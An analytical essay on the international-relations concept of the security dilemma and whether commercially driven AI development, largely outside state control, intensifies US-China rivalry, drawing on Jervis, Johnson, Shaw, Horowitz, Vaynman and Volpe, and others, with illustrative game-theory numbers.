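# The AI security dilemma and the limits of state control over AI companies

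## What a security dilemma is

A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so that they respond and all may end up worse off. International relations scholars coined the term and use it to explain arms races, and some wars, between countries that would have preferred to be left alone. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) gives building weapons, putting forces on alert and forming alliances as examples of such steps. Some writers have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. James Johnson, for example, argues that AI intensifies the dilemma partly because companies outside state control drive the technology. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what the older theory assumes about states and about who decides what they build.

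### A spiral that nobody wants

The term "security dilemma" dates from John Herz's 1950 paper. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* treated the standoff between two nuclear-armed blocs as the extreme form of a very old problem. Herz starts with separate groups that have no common authority above them. Scholars call this anarchy, though they don't mean disorder. Even if no group is malicious, each worries that another will attack or dominate it, and so it gathers power. The others, now less secure, must "prepare for the worst" and gather power in turn. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the process has no natural stopping point.

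The historian Herbert Butterfield approached the security dilemma by asking who is to blame for war. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), first given as a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, he pointed out that one or two people in the nineteenth century foresaw the great wars of the twentieth without knowing which country would be the chief offender. He reasoned that the situation itself must have been pushing countries towards war. During the fighting each side sees only the enemy's sins, but long afterwards historians often find that both sides were half right and were caught in a "terrible predicament". Butterfield argued that in such a situation an ordinary amount of greed and wilfulness is enough to lead to war.

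Most later work starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who compared states with householders in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain, however, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, British ministers saw it as a weapon against Britain. Jervis calls their view half correct. Germany did intend the fleet as an instrument against Britain, but the British tended to overlook that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

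Uncertainty about intentions keeps the process going, and better intelligence cannot fully remove it. Even a government that knew its rival's current intentions would learn little about those of the rival's future leaders, whom today's leaders cannot bind. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive also tends to assume that everybody else knows it, so when the rival arms in reply, hostility looks like the only explanation. Jervis cites the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, said that any nation that felt the treaty was directed against it should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. His reasoning meant that any Soviet objection to the treaty would be taken as an admission of aggressive intent.

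### Two variables and four situations

If anarchy is constant, something else must explain why states are sometimes hostile to each other and sometimes fairly relaxed. Jervis asks, "Why are we not all dead?" and answers that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things that vary.

One factor is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given the technology of the time. This depends partly on how much a state must spend to offset its rival's forces. Suppose, for illustration, that each state can offset an increase in its rival's forces with an increase half as large. A first increase of 100 then leads to increases of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the total never passes 200. If each response must instead be a fifth larger than the increase before it, the increases keep growing. The balance also depends on whether a state does better to strike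 first or to wait, given the forces it already has. Cost mostly affects arms races, while timing mostly affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

The second variable is distinguishability, which is how well outsiders can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, is recognisably defensive because it cannot advance on a neighbour's capital. When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognise one another, get warning when another state starts buying offensive weapons, and know which weapons to ban. For this reason, Jervis thought that a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures nearly abolishes the security dilemma, whereas an advantage for the defence only eases it.

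It is often unclear whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles seem about as defensive as a weapon can be, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops. Civilian projects can raise the same problem. In the late nineteenth century, governments watched each other's railway building closely because railways could carry soldiers as well as freight. A line with no commercial value caused more alarm, since only a military purpose could explain it. Outsiders could therefore infer much less from a line with plenty of freight to carry. Jervis concedes that no definition sharply separates offence from defence, but he reasonably argues that some cases are still clearly one or the other.

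Putting the two variables together gives four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive postures** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best protection | A dilemma, but a milder one: states of similar strength can often all be fairly safe |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can act differently from aggressors and get warning | "Doubly stable": defence is effective and alarms nobody |

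Jervis thinks the milder dilemma at the top right matches most periods of history. His nearest example of the doubly dangerous case is Europe before 1914. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and governments expected the next one to be the same. They made alliances in advance and raised their military budgets sharply when rivals did. Their generals believed that whichever army moved first could advance far enough to wreck the other side's mobilisation, so waiting seemed reckless once war looked likely. The same governments behaved differently at sea, where everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbour. When war came, each navy prepared to defend itself.

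The generals were wrong. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that Europe would have been in the doubly stable situation if its leaders had understood the technology they already had. This is not quite consistent with his claim a few pages earlier that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of that period, which would make it a case of the milder dilemma. Either way, the dilemma depended on what governments believed about weapons, and they can be badly mistaken even about weapons they own and have tested. The example is also less clear-cut than textbooks suggest, because Jervis puts much of the blame on Germany's ill-chosen policy and admits that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers got through several earlier crises without a war.

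### States that want safety and states that want more

In Germany's case, the fear may simply have been justified. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) takes the core of Jervis's argument to be that states seeking only security can still fuel competition and sour their relations. If a state wants its neighbour's land and the neighbour arms in response, neither is in a security dilemma. The neighbour has judged the threat correctly, and no amount of reassurance will remove it. A true dilemma arises only between states that would be content with safety, because they end up in a conflict that none of them wants.

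Some critics think that greedy states, meaning those bent on expansion, account for most of what the theory claims to explain. According to Justin Brown's *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics Between the United States and China*, an article in a student journal, Glaser considered this objection and two others, that the dilemma does not exist and that the theory of offence and defence is flawed, and found merit only in the one about greedy states. Brown also takes from the political scientist Shiping Tang four conditions for calling something a security dilemma. Both states must be seeking security, they must be building up power or capabilities as a defence against uncertainty, and there must be an identifiable cycle of action and reaction. The fourth condition concerns the offence-defence balance. These conditions are useful because people who use the term loosely often point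 to the cycle and assume the motives.

Butterfield faced the same objection early. When he reprinted his lecture in a book, The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* (1951) questioned whether he had carried Christian charity almost to excess, since the power of bad men is never negligible. The obvious example was the 1930s. British leaders believed that better diplomacy would have prevented the First World War, so they assumed Hitler had limited and partly legitimate grievances. Jervis observes that their policy "helped destroy Europe", though it was well designed for a Germany content with its borders.

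So a government can err in either direction, and it must choose without seeing its rival's motives. A frightened state and a greedy one may well buy the same weapons, which is the practical reason distinguishability matters so much. Motives can also be mixed, as Germany's were before 1914, so deciding whether a rivalry is a security dilemma is partly a judgement about motives that nobody can directly observe.

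### The stag hunt

A simple game shows how two states that want the same outcome can fail to reach it. In Rousseau's story, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but the stag escapes if any of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Jervis applies this to arms. Each side most prefers mutual restraint, then being armed while the other is not, then an arms race, and last being disarmed while the other is armed. Officials sometimes reason in nearly these terms. A British army memorandum of 1903 examined what would happen if Britain built a railway towards the Persian frontier, if Russia did, and if both did. It recommended building, but left out the case in which neither did.

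The numbers below are invented for illustration. They show what one state gets in each case, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. If the state holds back, it gets 4 if the rival does too and nothing otherwise, so holding back is worth 4*p* on average. If the state arms, it gets 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival arms, so arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average. Holding back is at least as good as arming only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least two thirds.

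That standard is hard to meet. A state that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival holding back, and wants the same outcome as the rival, will still arm, because the expected payoff is 2.6 from arming and 2.4 from holding back. The rival is making the same calculation, and any sign of doubt from one state lowers the other's estimate. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are each stable once both states expect them.

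How sure a state must be that the other side will disarm depends on how badly it would fare if it disarmed alone. If that would be a catastrophe, worth −2 instead of 0, the state needs to be 80 per cent sure. If it could recover, so that the worst case is worth 1, it needs to be only 50 per cent sure. Jervis considered this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the dilemma, which is why large states with defensible borders can be more trusting than small exposed ones. Inspections help by raising *p*, and breaking a large bargain into many small ones limits the damage from a single betrayal.

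In a prisoner's dilemma, arming alone has the highest payoff, say 5 instead of 3, so each side does better by arming whatever the other does. Yet both would still prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. Reassurance can lead both sides to restraint in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it just shows each side that it can exploit the other.

### Who decides what gets built

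This model treats the state as a single player that estimates the odds, makes a choice and carries it out. Jervis does consider domestic interests, remarking that cooperation becomes especially hard if a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake. His point holds in the illustrative example, where adding half a point to the value of arming, whatever the rival does, raises the threshold for cooperation from two thirds to five sixths. If a full point is added, the state must be certain that its rival will cooperate, and anything more turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Even so, the lobby only changes what the government wants, and the government still decides whether to buy arms.

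AI fits that description less obviously than warships do, and explaining why requires a few terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build nearly all of them, largely for civilian customers. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight. Both training and large-scale use depend on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres.

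A state can hold back in such a field only if it can make its companies hold back and its rival believes that it can. The estimate *p* therefore covers both the other government's intentions and its control over firms that have their own plans and customers. The classic theory did not need to separate the two because it assumed that a state decides what gets built on its territory.

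## The argument that AI makes the dilemma worse

Early writing on AI and the security dilemma dealt mostly with uncertainty and treated companies as a complication. James Johnson later presented them as a cause. It is fairly easy to show that nobody knows what AI will do to warfare, but Johnson's version requires evidence that states cannot control the companies developing AI and that rivals arm for this reason, which is much harder to show.

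### Doubts about use and doubts about power

The earlier version is clearest in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018), an essay by a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Meserole argued that major new military technologies have always made the dilemma worse, because they leave states unsure how a rival will use them and how powerful the technologies will become. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what radar, aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew for certain how armies would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War the uncertainty was about power, as Washington and Moscow each worried that the other might develop more powerful nuclear missiles.

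Meserole thought that AI created doubt about both how it would be used and how powerful it would become. Armed forces build AI into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems, so a general can't inspect it as a single weapon, and a rival might gain a large advantage by using quite ordinary AI in an unexpected way. He considered the doubt about power even greater. Algorithms, data and computing power had each improved at a fairly regular exponential rate, which made short-run forecasts reliable but long-run ones hardly possible. The possibility that a rival will find the answers first is enough to alarm a military planner.

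This adds to Jervis's account, in which states are mainly uncertain about each other's intentions. Misjudging those intentions is more dangerous if a rival might acquire a weapon that can't be countered. In the stag hunt, a state must then be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

In discussing remedies, Meserole wrote that armed forces had developed most major new military technologies themselves, whereas commerce drives the development of AI, which also depends on a global supply chain. He thought this complicated strategy, but he also saw an advantage, because foreign governments can learn something about the state of the art from products on sale that a secret military laboratory would have hidden. He was more hopeful about commerce on this point than most later writers.

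For doubts about use, he recommended war games, exercises in which staff play the enemy, and public demonstrations such as a Chinese navy test of more than 50 drones. A rival that has watched the drones has less to guess about, although it may well be more frightened. For doubts about future power, he gave the United States and China three options:

- **Full cooperation** would mean open trade in commercial AI, with joint bodies to monitor military uses. Meserole called it a non-starter, since neither country would accept the dependence on the other.
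- **Full competition** would mean strict export controls and a bigger effort at home. He thought neither country could afford to separate the supply chains completely, and both would lose the information that markets provide.
- **Partial cooperation** would mean controls on selected hardware and software, together with official channels for sharing information about the technologies affected.

He chose partial cooperation as the "least worst option" and suggested trading fairly freely in AI applications while restricting the hardware needed to produce them. His examples were quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain. Neither is used to train today's frontier models, but his suggestion does not depend on those examples. It also requires fairly little of governments, which can restrict exports by stopping goods at the border, without telling any company what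 to develop.

### Johnson's three new features

Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argued in *Artificial intelligence and future warfare* (2019) that the uncertainties and vulnerabilities that come with AI's rapid diffusion could, if unchecked, become a major source of instability and great-power rivalry. His 2020 article in *The Washington Quarterly* on AI in nuclear warfare includes the phrase "a perfect storm of instability" in its title. *AI and the Bomb* (Johnson, 2023) examines how AI affects several ideas from Cold War nuclear strategy, including deterrence and the security dilemma.

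Its fourth chapter covers what Johnson calls the "AI-security dilemma". A table there sorts the influences on the dilemma into "regulators", which keep it in check, and "aggravators", which make it worse. According to a summary on the website Stratheia, the chapter covers psychology, the offence-defence balance and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. It applies these to the United States and China, then examines how much depends on leaders' personalities and on whether a state is democratic or autocratic.

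Some of these influences could work in either direction. The think tank CNAS (2019) called it an open question whether drone swarms and tools for finding software vulnerabilities would help attackers or defenders more. Johnson therefore needs reasons beyond the offence-defence balance to explain why AI would make the dilemma worse.

Arms Control Today's book review *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) reports three reasons AI may worsen the security dilemma. One is that AI breakthroughs may come extraordinarily fast, which gives competing states a reason to move first rather than risk coming second. The US National Security Commission on AI reasoned this way when it called defending without AI against adversaries that have it "an invitation to disaster." Europe's generals faced similar pressure in 1914, but with AI the advantage goes to whoever gets the technology first, and no one has to attack to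 gain it. The argument also depends on a technical lead becoming a military one. Meserole treated that as a possibility, which may be enough for a planner to act on.

Johnson also argues that AI worsens the dilemma because civilians may hold capabilities with a hidden offensive use, such as the enormous quantities of data from communication and navigation satellites. States in the traditional dilemma misread each other's defensive weapons, and with AI they can also misread products that look peaceful and commercial. Jervis's railway example shows that this problem is older than AI, so AI probably changes only its extent, which depends on how foreign governments judge civilian AI.

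The last reason is that commercial and market forces drive the dilemma, and states do not have positive control over them. On this account, states increasingly fear what private firms do, as well as what other states do.

Johnson concludes that AI is "a dilemma aggravator primus inter pares", or first among equals. He ranks it first because the three features occur together. A breakthrough might come suddenly from a laboratory that looked civilian, without any government having ordered it. A rival would then have little warning, no clear sign of military intent, and perhaps nobody to bargain with. Jervis's peaceful states relied to some degree on warning, clear signs of intent, and someone to bargain with to avoid an arms race.

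The ranking is less informative than it seems, because Johnson uses "AI" to mean a group of technologies that includes cyberspace, space technology, GPS and 3D printing. This group already contains several of the technologies that AI is ranked against. According to Stratheia, he also regards AI as a product of wider technological change, and attributes faster warfare and shorter decision times to that change as a whole. The three features seem more useful, since each can be true or false regardless of the ranking.

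Johnson opens the book with a fictional war. At 6.30 one morning in 2025, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel, and by 7.55 an American AI system is recommending a limited nuclear strike on the Chinese mainland. Companies play a smaller part in the story than the third feature might suggest. Both armed forces use AI for strategic decisions partly because commercially produced AI has improved rapidly, but the two governments rush unfinished systems into service, each from fear of falling behind. Since no company defies anyone, the story illustrates speed and the fear of coming second much better than a loss of control over firms. To his credit, Johnson does not present it as evidence. He calls the link between AI and the risk of nuclear war "ultimately an empirical question" and explains that he relies on imagined cases because real ones are so scarce.

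His later work also emphasizes speed, as well as opacity, where operators cannot tell why a system recommends what it does. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) describes two more imaginary wars over Taiwan, one of which reaches a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours. Johnson asks governments to test military AI rigorously, require human oversight of critical operations and extend arms control agreements to cover it. These remedies are for systems that armed forces choose to buy and operate. Weak control over companies is therefore one part of his argument about AI and war, and much of the rest could hold without it.

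### Who wrote the sentence about market forces

One sentence from the chapter has circulated more widely than the chapter itself. It attributes the AI security dilemma to "commercial and market forces not under the positive control of states". Readers who see it quoted elsewhere could easily assume the words are Johnson's.

The sentence appears in a review of *AI and the Bomb* in the December 2023 issue of *Arms Control Today*. The Arms Control Association (2023), which publishes the magazine, listed the reviewer in its newsletter as Douglas B. Shaw. Shaw was an adviser to the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, and moderated the seminar on the book described in NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*. He knew the argument well and admired it. His review puts quotation marks around "primus inter pares" and many other phrases of Johnson's,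 but not around this sentence, which is therefore properly credited to Shaw as a paraphrase of Johnson's idea. Chapter 4 may contain something similar, since reviewers often paraphrase closely, but the review gives no grounds for quoting the words as Johnson's.

Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* brought the sentence to a wider public, attributing it to "one scholar". The article evidently dates from 2024, since it describes Donald Trump as a former president who has vowed to repeal Joe Biden's order on AI. It omits Shaw's first word, "Third", which makes market forces appear to be the whole explanation. In the review, they are one of three features that together make the dilemma worse.

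The article also uses the sentence in a different argument, that technology companies and their allies exploit fear of China to block regulation. It cites the Republican House leader Steve Scalise, who said that his party would not support any meaningful regulation of AI. If companies go their own way because of lobbying, then the government could control them but has been persuaded not to, whereas Johnson's claim, as Shaw reports it, is that control is missing. The article illustrates the sentence with White Stork, a start-up that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded in 2023 to develop attack drones for Ukraine. White Stork is an odd example of market forces outside state control, because a company that makes weapons for a government at war is serving a state's purposes fairly directly.

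### Four claims in one sentence

Shaw's sentence contains several claims, and it would be a mistake to accept or reject them together:

- Companies, and not governments, lead innovation in AI.
- Profit is what moves these companies.
- Governments cannot direct them.
- Rival states react to what the companies do.

Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the next. A private shipyard can be the best in the world and work entirely for profit, and still build exactly what the navy orders. Likewise, even overwhelming evidence that companies lead in AI and want to make money would not show whether governments can direct them.

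Responsible Statecraft describes AI companies as motivated both by profit and by a wish to keep the United States militarily ahead of China. If the patriotic motive is strong, a company may do much of what its government wants without being ordered to. If profit dominates, one objection is that a firm seeking profit is not a state seeking security, so the word "dilemma" may not apply.

Whether governments can direct companies depends on what "positive control" means. The phrase is also used in nuclear command, as when Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes of "positive human control" over the use of nuclear weapons. For companies, a sensible meaning is a government's power to direct what they build, for whom and when. A government with only blocking power can forbid or stop something, such as the release of a model, but cannot direct what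 the company does instead, such as building a different one. A government may also have either power and decline to use it. To an anxious rival, unwillingness and inability can look much the same, but they call for different remedies because an unwilling government can change its mind.

In Shaw's stronger version of the claim about rivals, states fear the firms themselves. In a weaker version, they fear the government that could use what a firm has built for military purposes. A state that fears a firm might ban its products or keep it out of sensitive networks. It would be more likely to build up its own forces if it feared the government behind the firm, and only that response looks much like the classic security dilemma.

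This claim is also in some tension with the one about control. In Jervis's spiral, governments read hostility into a rival's weapons. But if the rival's companies act on their own, a powerful new model is very little evidence of what its government intends. A state that understood this would still worry about the capability, but it would have less reason to infer hostility. If it instead assumes that the other government directs everything its companies do, it will react as though control were complete, and the actual lack of control will not reassure it. The argument is strongest when foreign officials think that the companies are beyond their government's control but still expect that government to benefit from whatever they produce.

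Competition between firms is also easy to confuse with competition between states. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. Shaw's sentence implies that the commercial race drives the political one. That may be true, but the two could also be running in parallel, or governments could be urging the companies on.

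### Control over companies in the stag hunt

A small extension of the stag hunt shows how much control could matter. It keeps the payoffs and the two-thirds threshold from the earlier example, and the new numbers are also invented for illustration.

Suppose a government wants restraint with probability 0.9 and, when it does, can make its companies comply with probability 0.7. The chance of actual restraint is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This is just below the two-thirds chance the rival needs to hold back, so the rival arms. With full control, the chance would be 0.9, and the rival would hold back.

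| Government wants restraint | Companies comply | Chance of restraint | Rival's payoff from holding back | Rival's payoff from arming | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 2.90 | Holds back |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 2.52 | 2.63 | Arms |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 2.80 | 2.70 | Holds back |

With these payoffs, a government that is 90 per cent likely to want restraint needs at least a 74 per cent chance of making its companies comply. If sudden breakthroughs make holding back alone a catastrophe, the earlier 80 per cent threshold applies, and the required chance of compliance rises to about 89 per cent. In the model, at least, weak control does more damage when the technology can produce sudden and decisive leads.

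The rival may also have trouble controlling its own companies. This does not change what the rival should try to do, because if it attempts restraint and its companies defy it, it ends up armed and receives the same payoff as if it had chosen to arm. But the problem lowers the other side's estimate of the chance that the rival will be restrained. Suppose each government is 90 per cent likely to want restraint and has a 70 per cent chance of enforcing it. Each then puts the chance of the other's restraint at 63 per cent, and both arm, even though the chance that both wanted restraint is 81 per cent if their wishes are independent.

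The example generously assumes that a company's project is at least as threatening as a government's and that the rival knows the probabilities. It also leaves out market forces. A company may drop a dangerous project because it is unprofitable, which would reassure the rival even though nobody ordered the company to stop.

The model also shows that restraint does not require positive control. To hold back, a government needs only the power to stop its companies. It needs positive control for more ambitious kinds of reassurance, such as steering companies towards products that foreigners can recognise as defensive. Evidence that Washington or Beijing cannot tell its companies what to build would therefore not prove that the two are unable to restrain a race. Proving that would require evidence that they cannot stop their companies either, or that their rivals do not believe they can.

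### The book's reception and another account of nuclear risk

Shaw, reviewing *AI and the Bomb* in *Arms Control Today*, called it the most important recent book on preventing nuclear war. In a line reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, Anna Nadibaidze wrote in *International Affairs* that the book seems meant for scholars of strategy but is also "crucial reading for policy-makers". Two years later, Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Shawn Lonergan of the US Army Reserve reviewed it in *Perspectives on Politics* (Lonergan and Lonergan (2025), in *AI and the Bomb*).

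Michael Horowitz's article in the *Texas National Security Review* is more useful for testing the argument because it gives a different account of where the nuclear danger comes from. Horowitz writes about strategic stability, by which he means a situation where no country feels pressure to strike first and war happens only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Stability depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a country could still use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. These include submarines and missiles on mobile launchers, which survive because they are hard to find.

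Horowitz sets out the case for alarm. AI might combine data from drones and sensors to track these hidden forces, which could tempt a state to strike first in a crisis. An AI system that detects missile launches would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones, and officers might trust it too much. Horowitz gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 reported a malfunction when his early-warning system showed an American attack. A future officer in his position might defer to the machine. Conventional war at machine speed could also lead governments to adopt riskier launch plans, for fear of losing before they have time to decide.

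Horowitz also finds the opposite case plausible. To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved. Monitoring submarines would take many sensors, better batteries and smaller electronics. Armed forces want their systems to work and are reluctant to give up control over nuclear weapons. Faster detection might even give leaders more time to think. He says there is not enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about which effect will be stronger.

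He proposes that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that raise the risk of rapid escalation. A state that fears losing its arsenal in a first strike may accept that risk. Experience also matters, because people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may later trust it too little.

In this account, companies may invent the technology, but governments decide whether to put it into nuclear systems. Horowitz cites the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons as a sign that even rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. His account is partly compatible with Johnson's, since commercial advances in sensors and pattern recognition could undermine a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. But if Johnson is right about AI in general, most rivals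 should feel less secure as companies advance the technology, whereas if Horowitz is right, the same advances should lead to dangerous nuclear choices mainly in states that already doubt their ability to retaliate.

Commercial involvement may even suggest a lower risk of accidents. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists commercial development among the marks of lower-risk applications, along with low stakes, time for human review and clear ways to judge performance. Lin is assessing whether a system will fail, but even a dependable commercial product can alarm a foreign government, and Johnson's concern is how rivals will interpret such systems. Horowitz's argument is also narrower than Johnson's. It covers particular uses of AI in and around nuclear forces and explicitly excludes artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that could follow broad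 instructions and design its own ways of solving new problems. It therefore does little to settle whether competition over frontier models is a security dilemma.

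## Why civilian AI alarms rival states

Companies usually release frontier models publicly, publishing some test scores and selling access mostly to people who want help with software or paperwork. Several things must happen before such a release provokes a rival state to respond. Foreign officials must notice that the model can do something armed forces would value, and they must be unable to tell whether the company's home government plans to use it that way. They must then plan for the worse possibility and act on that plan, either by restricting what the other country can buy or by building up their own forces. Any of these steps may fail to occur, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

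The launch usually doesn't make the other government look more hostile. Suppose a rival sees a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) that the other country has a hidden military AI programme. That country would let a profitable product go on sale whether or not it had such a programme, so the launch is no evidence either way and the estimate stays at 30 per cent. But the programme, if it exists, could now do more damage.

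A rival can learn more by looking for missile silos. Suppose satellites would find silos in 80 per cent of countries with a missile programme, and would mistake something else for a silo in 5 per cent of countries without one. Starting from the same 30 per cent, finding a silo raises the rival's estimate that a country has a missile programme to about 87 per cent, and finding none lowers it to about 8 per cent. Having no silos therefore does a lot to reassure a peaceful country's rivals, but the country has no comparable way to lower their estimate when it has a civilian AI model.

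### Where arms control fails

Jervis asked whether outsiders could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask instead whether outsiders can tell military activity from civilian activity. They judge how distinguishable the two are by a technology's physical features, how far its military and civilian versions share a development path, where and how states deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. Warships have heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lack, whereas some biological agents with peaceful uses are microscopic.

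Their other variable is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It matters because inspectors might accidentally learn about more than they came to check. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may also see how the country builds its other military drones, which plants it would rely on in wartime, and the design of a valuable commercial power system. Nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so an inspector there learns little about anything else.

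Low distinguishability means states need more inspection, and high integration makes each inspection more dangerous to the state that allows it. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies into four groups, and some technologies changed groups over time.

| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles from about 1970 | States avoid or restrict inspections: warships, aircraft |
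| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Intrusive inspections are necessary but tolerable: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, space technology from about 1970 |

Soviet missiles and space rockets became more distinct while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating arms limits. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

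Early satellites had few uses, and American analysts were confident that they could recognise a weapon in orbit. Later spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle among banned anti-satellite systems. The Americans answered that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Meanwhile, armed forces and many businesses had become dependent on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information inspections disclosed could pose an unacceptable risk. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

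Bad relations would explain those failures more simply. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same governments signed a missile treaty in June of that year. The reply is good, but it rests on one comparison. The dead zone also holds only five technologies, and states did agree to a treaty on one of them, biotechnology, although that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems.

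Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too. Any sign of a system's purpose would probably lie deep in its code, and a state that opened the code to inspectors might reveal how many of its other systems work. The prediction is plausible, but the data support it less directly than they support the findings about missiles. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that are only components of weapons or improvements to them, such as microprocessors and stealth, and they describe AI in much the same way, as an enabling technology. They also concede that states may have made no agreements about the excluded technologies because states had little to gain from restraint. Cyber weapons and drones, which the data do include, are probably a better guide to AI.

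One suggested alternative is to regulate what states do with AI rather than what they possess. A government can often observe the effects of an attack without seeing the attacker's code. Proponents of this approach acknowledge that nobody detects a violation until after the damage.

### The cost of turning a product into a weapon

Many civilian technologies could serve an army, and how much this worries a rival state depends on how much time and money it takes to convert them. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) argues that foundation models have made conversion unusually cheap. Developers train these large models on very broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. Today's frontier models are the most capable examples. An older image-recognition system did one job and had to be retrained for another, whereas a foundation model can already do much of the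 new job.

Hickey examines each stage of AI development for signs that would let an outsider tell what a model is for. The inputs are data, algorithms and computing power, which serve almost any purpose, though he thinks computing power offers the best hope of telling uses apart. Training makes the purpose harder to identify, because the more general a model is, the less its abilities reveal about its intended use. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics decide whom to treat first on a battlefield, and one that handles customer support could sort intelligence reports. Developers then build the model into particular systems, but a tool that plans commercial deliveries can also plan military supplies. At the last stage, deployment, outsiders can observe a company's choice of partners and its rules on use.

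He acknowledges that converting a model to military use takes work. An armed force still has to connect it to its equipment, test it under military conditions and make it work with older systems. He also thinks foundation models could reduce the ambiguity by searching large amounts of information for signs of military activity. But they can also produce convincing false information, and he leaves open which effect will be larger.

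In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) describe AI companies already working with armed forces to adapt commercial models using military data, and proposals to use such models to find targets. They believe public debate has focused too much on whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, when surveillance and targeting are the military uses closest to actual practice. Commercial models learn partly from civilians' personal data, which surveillance systems also need.

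The account by Khlaaf and colleagues both supports and qualifies Hickey's. They argue that neural networks cannot do tasks outside the data they learned from, and that narrow models built for one military purpose do that job better than general models. If they are right, rivals can learn less about military strength from the public product than its general abilities suggest, and the military data and testing matter more. They also propose separating military AI from commercial foundation models altogether, to improve security and protect civilians. If rivals could see the separation, it would have a further benefit, because they could infer less about the next weapon from a commercial launch.

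### A general model that can attack a network

The gap between product and weapon looks smallest in cyber operations. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran trials in which general-purpose models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. No defence ministry had ordered these models as weapons. Companies want models that write and repair software to be able to complete long technical tasks, and the same ability is useful for breaking into networks.

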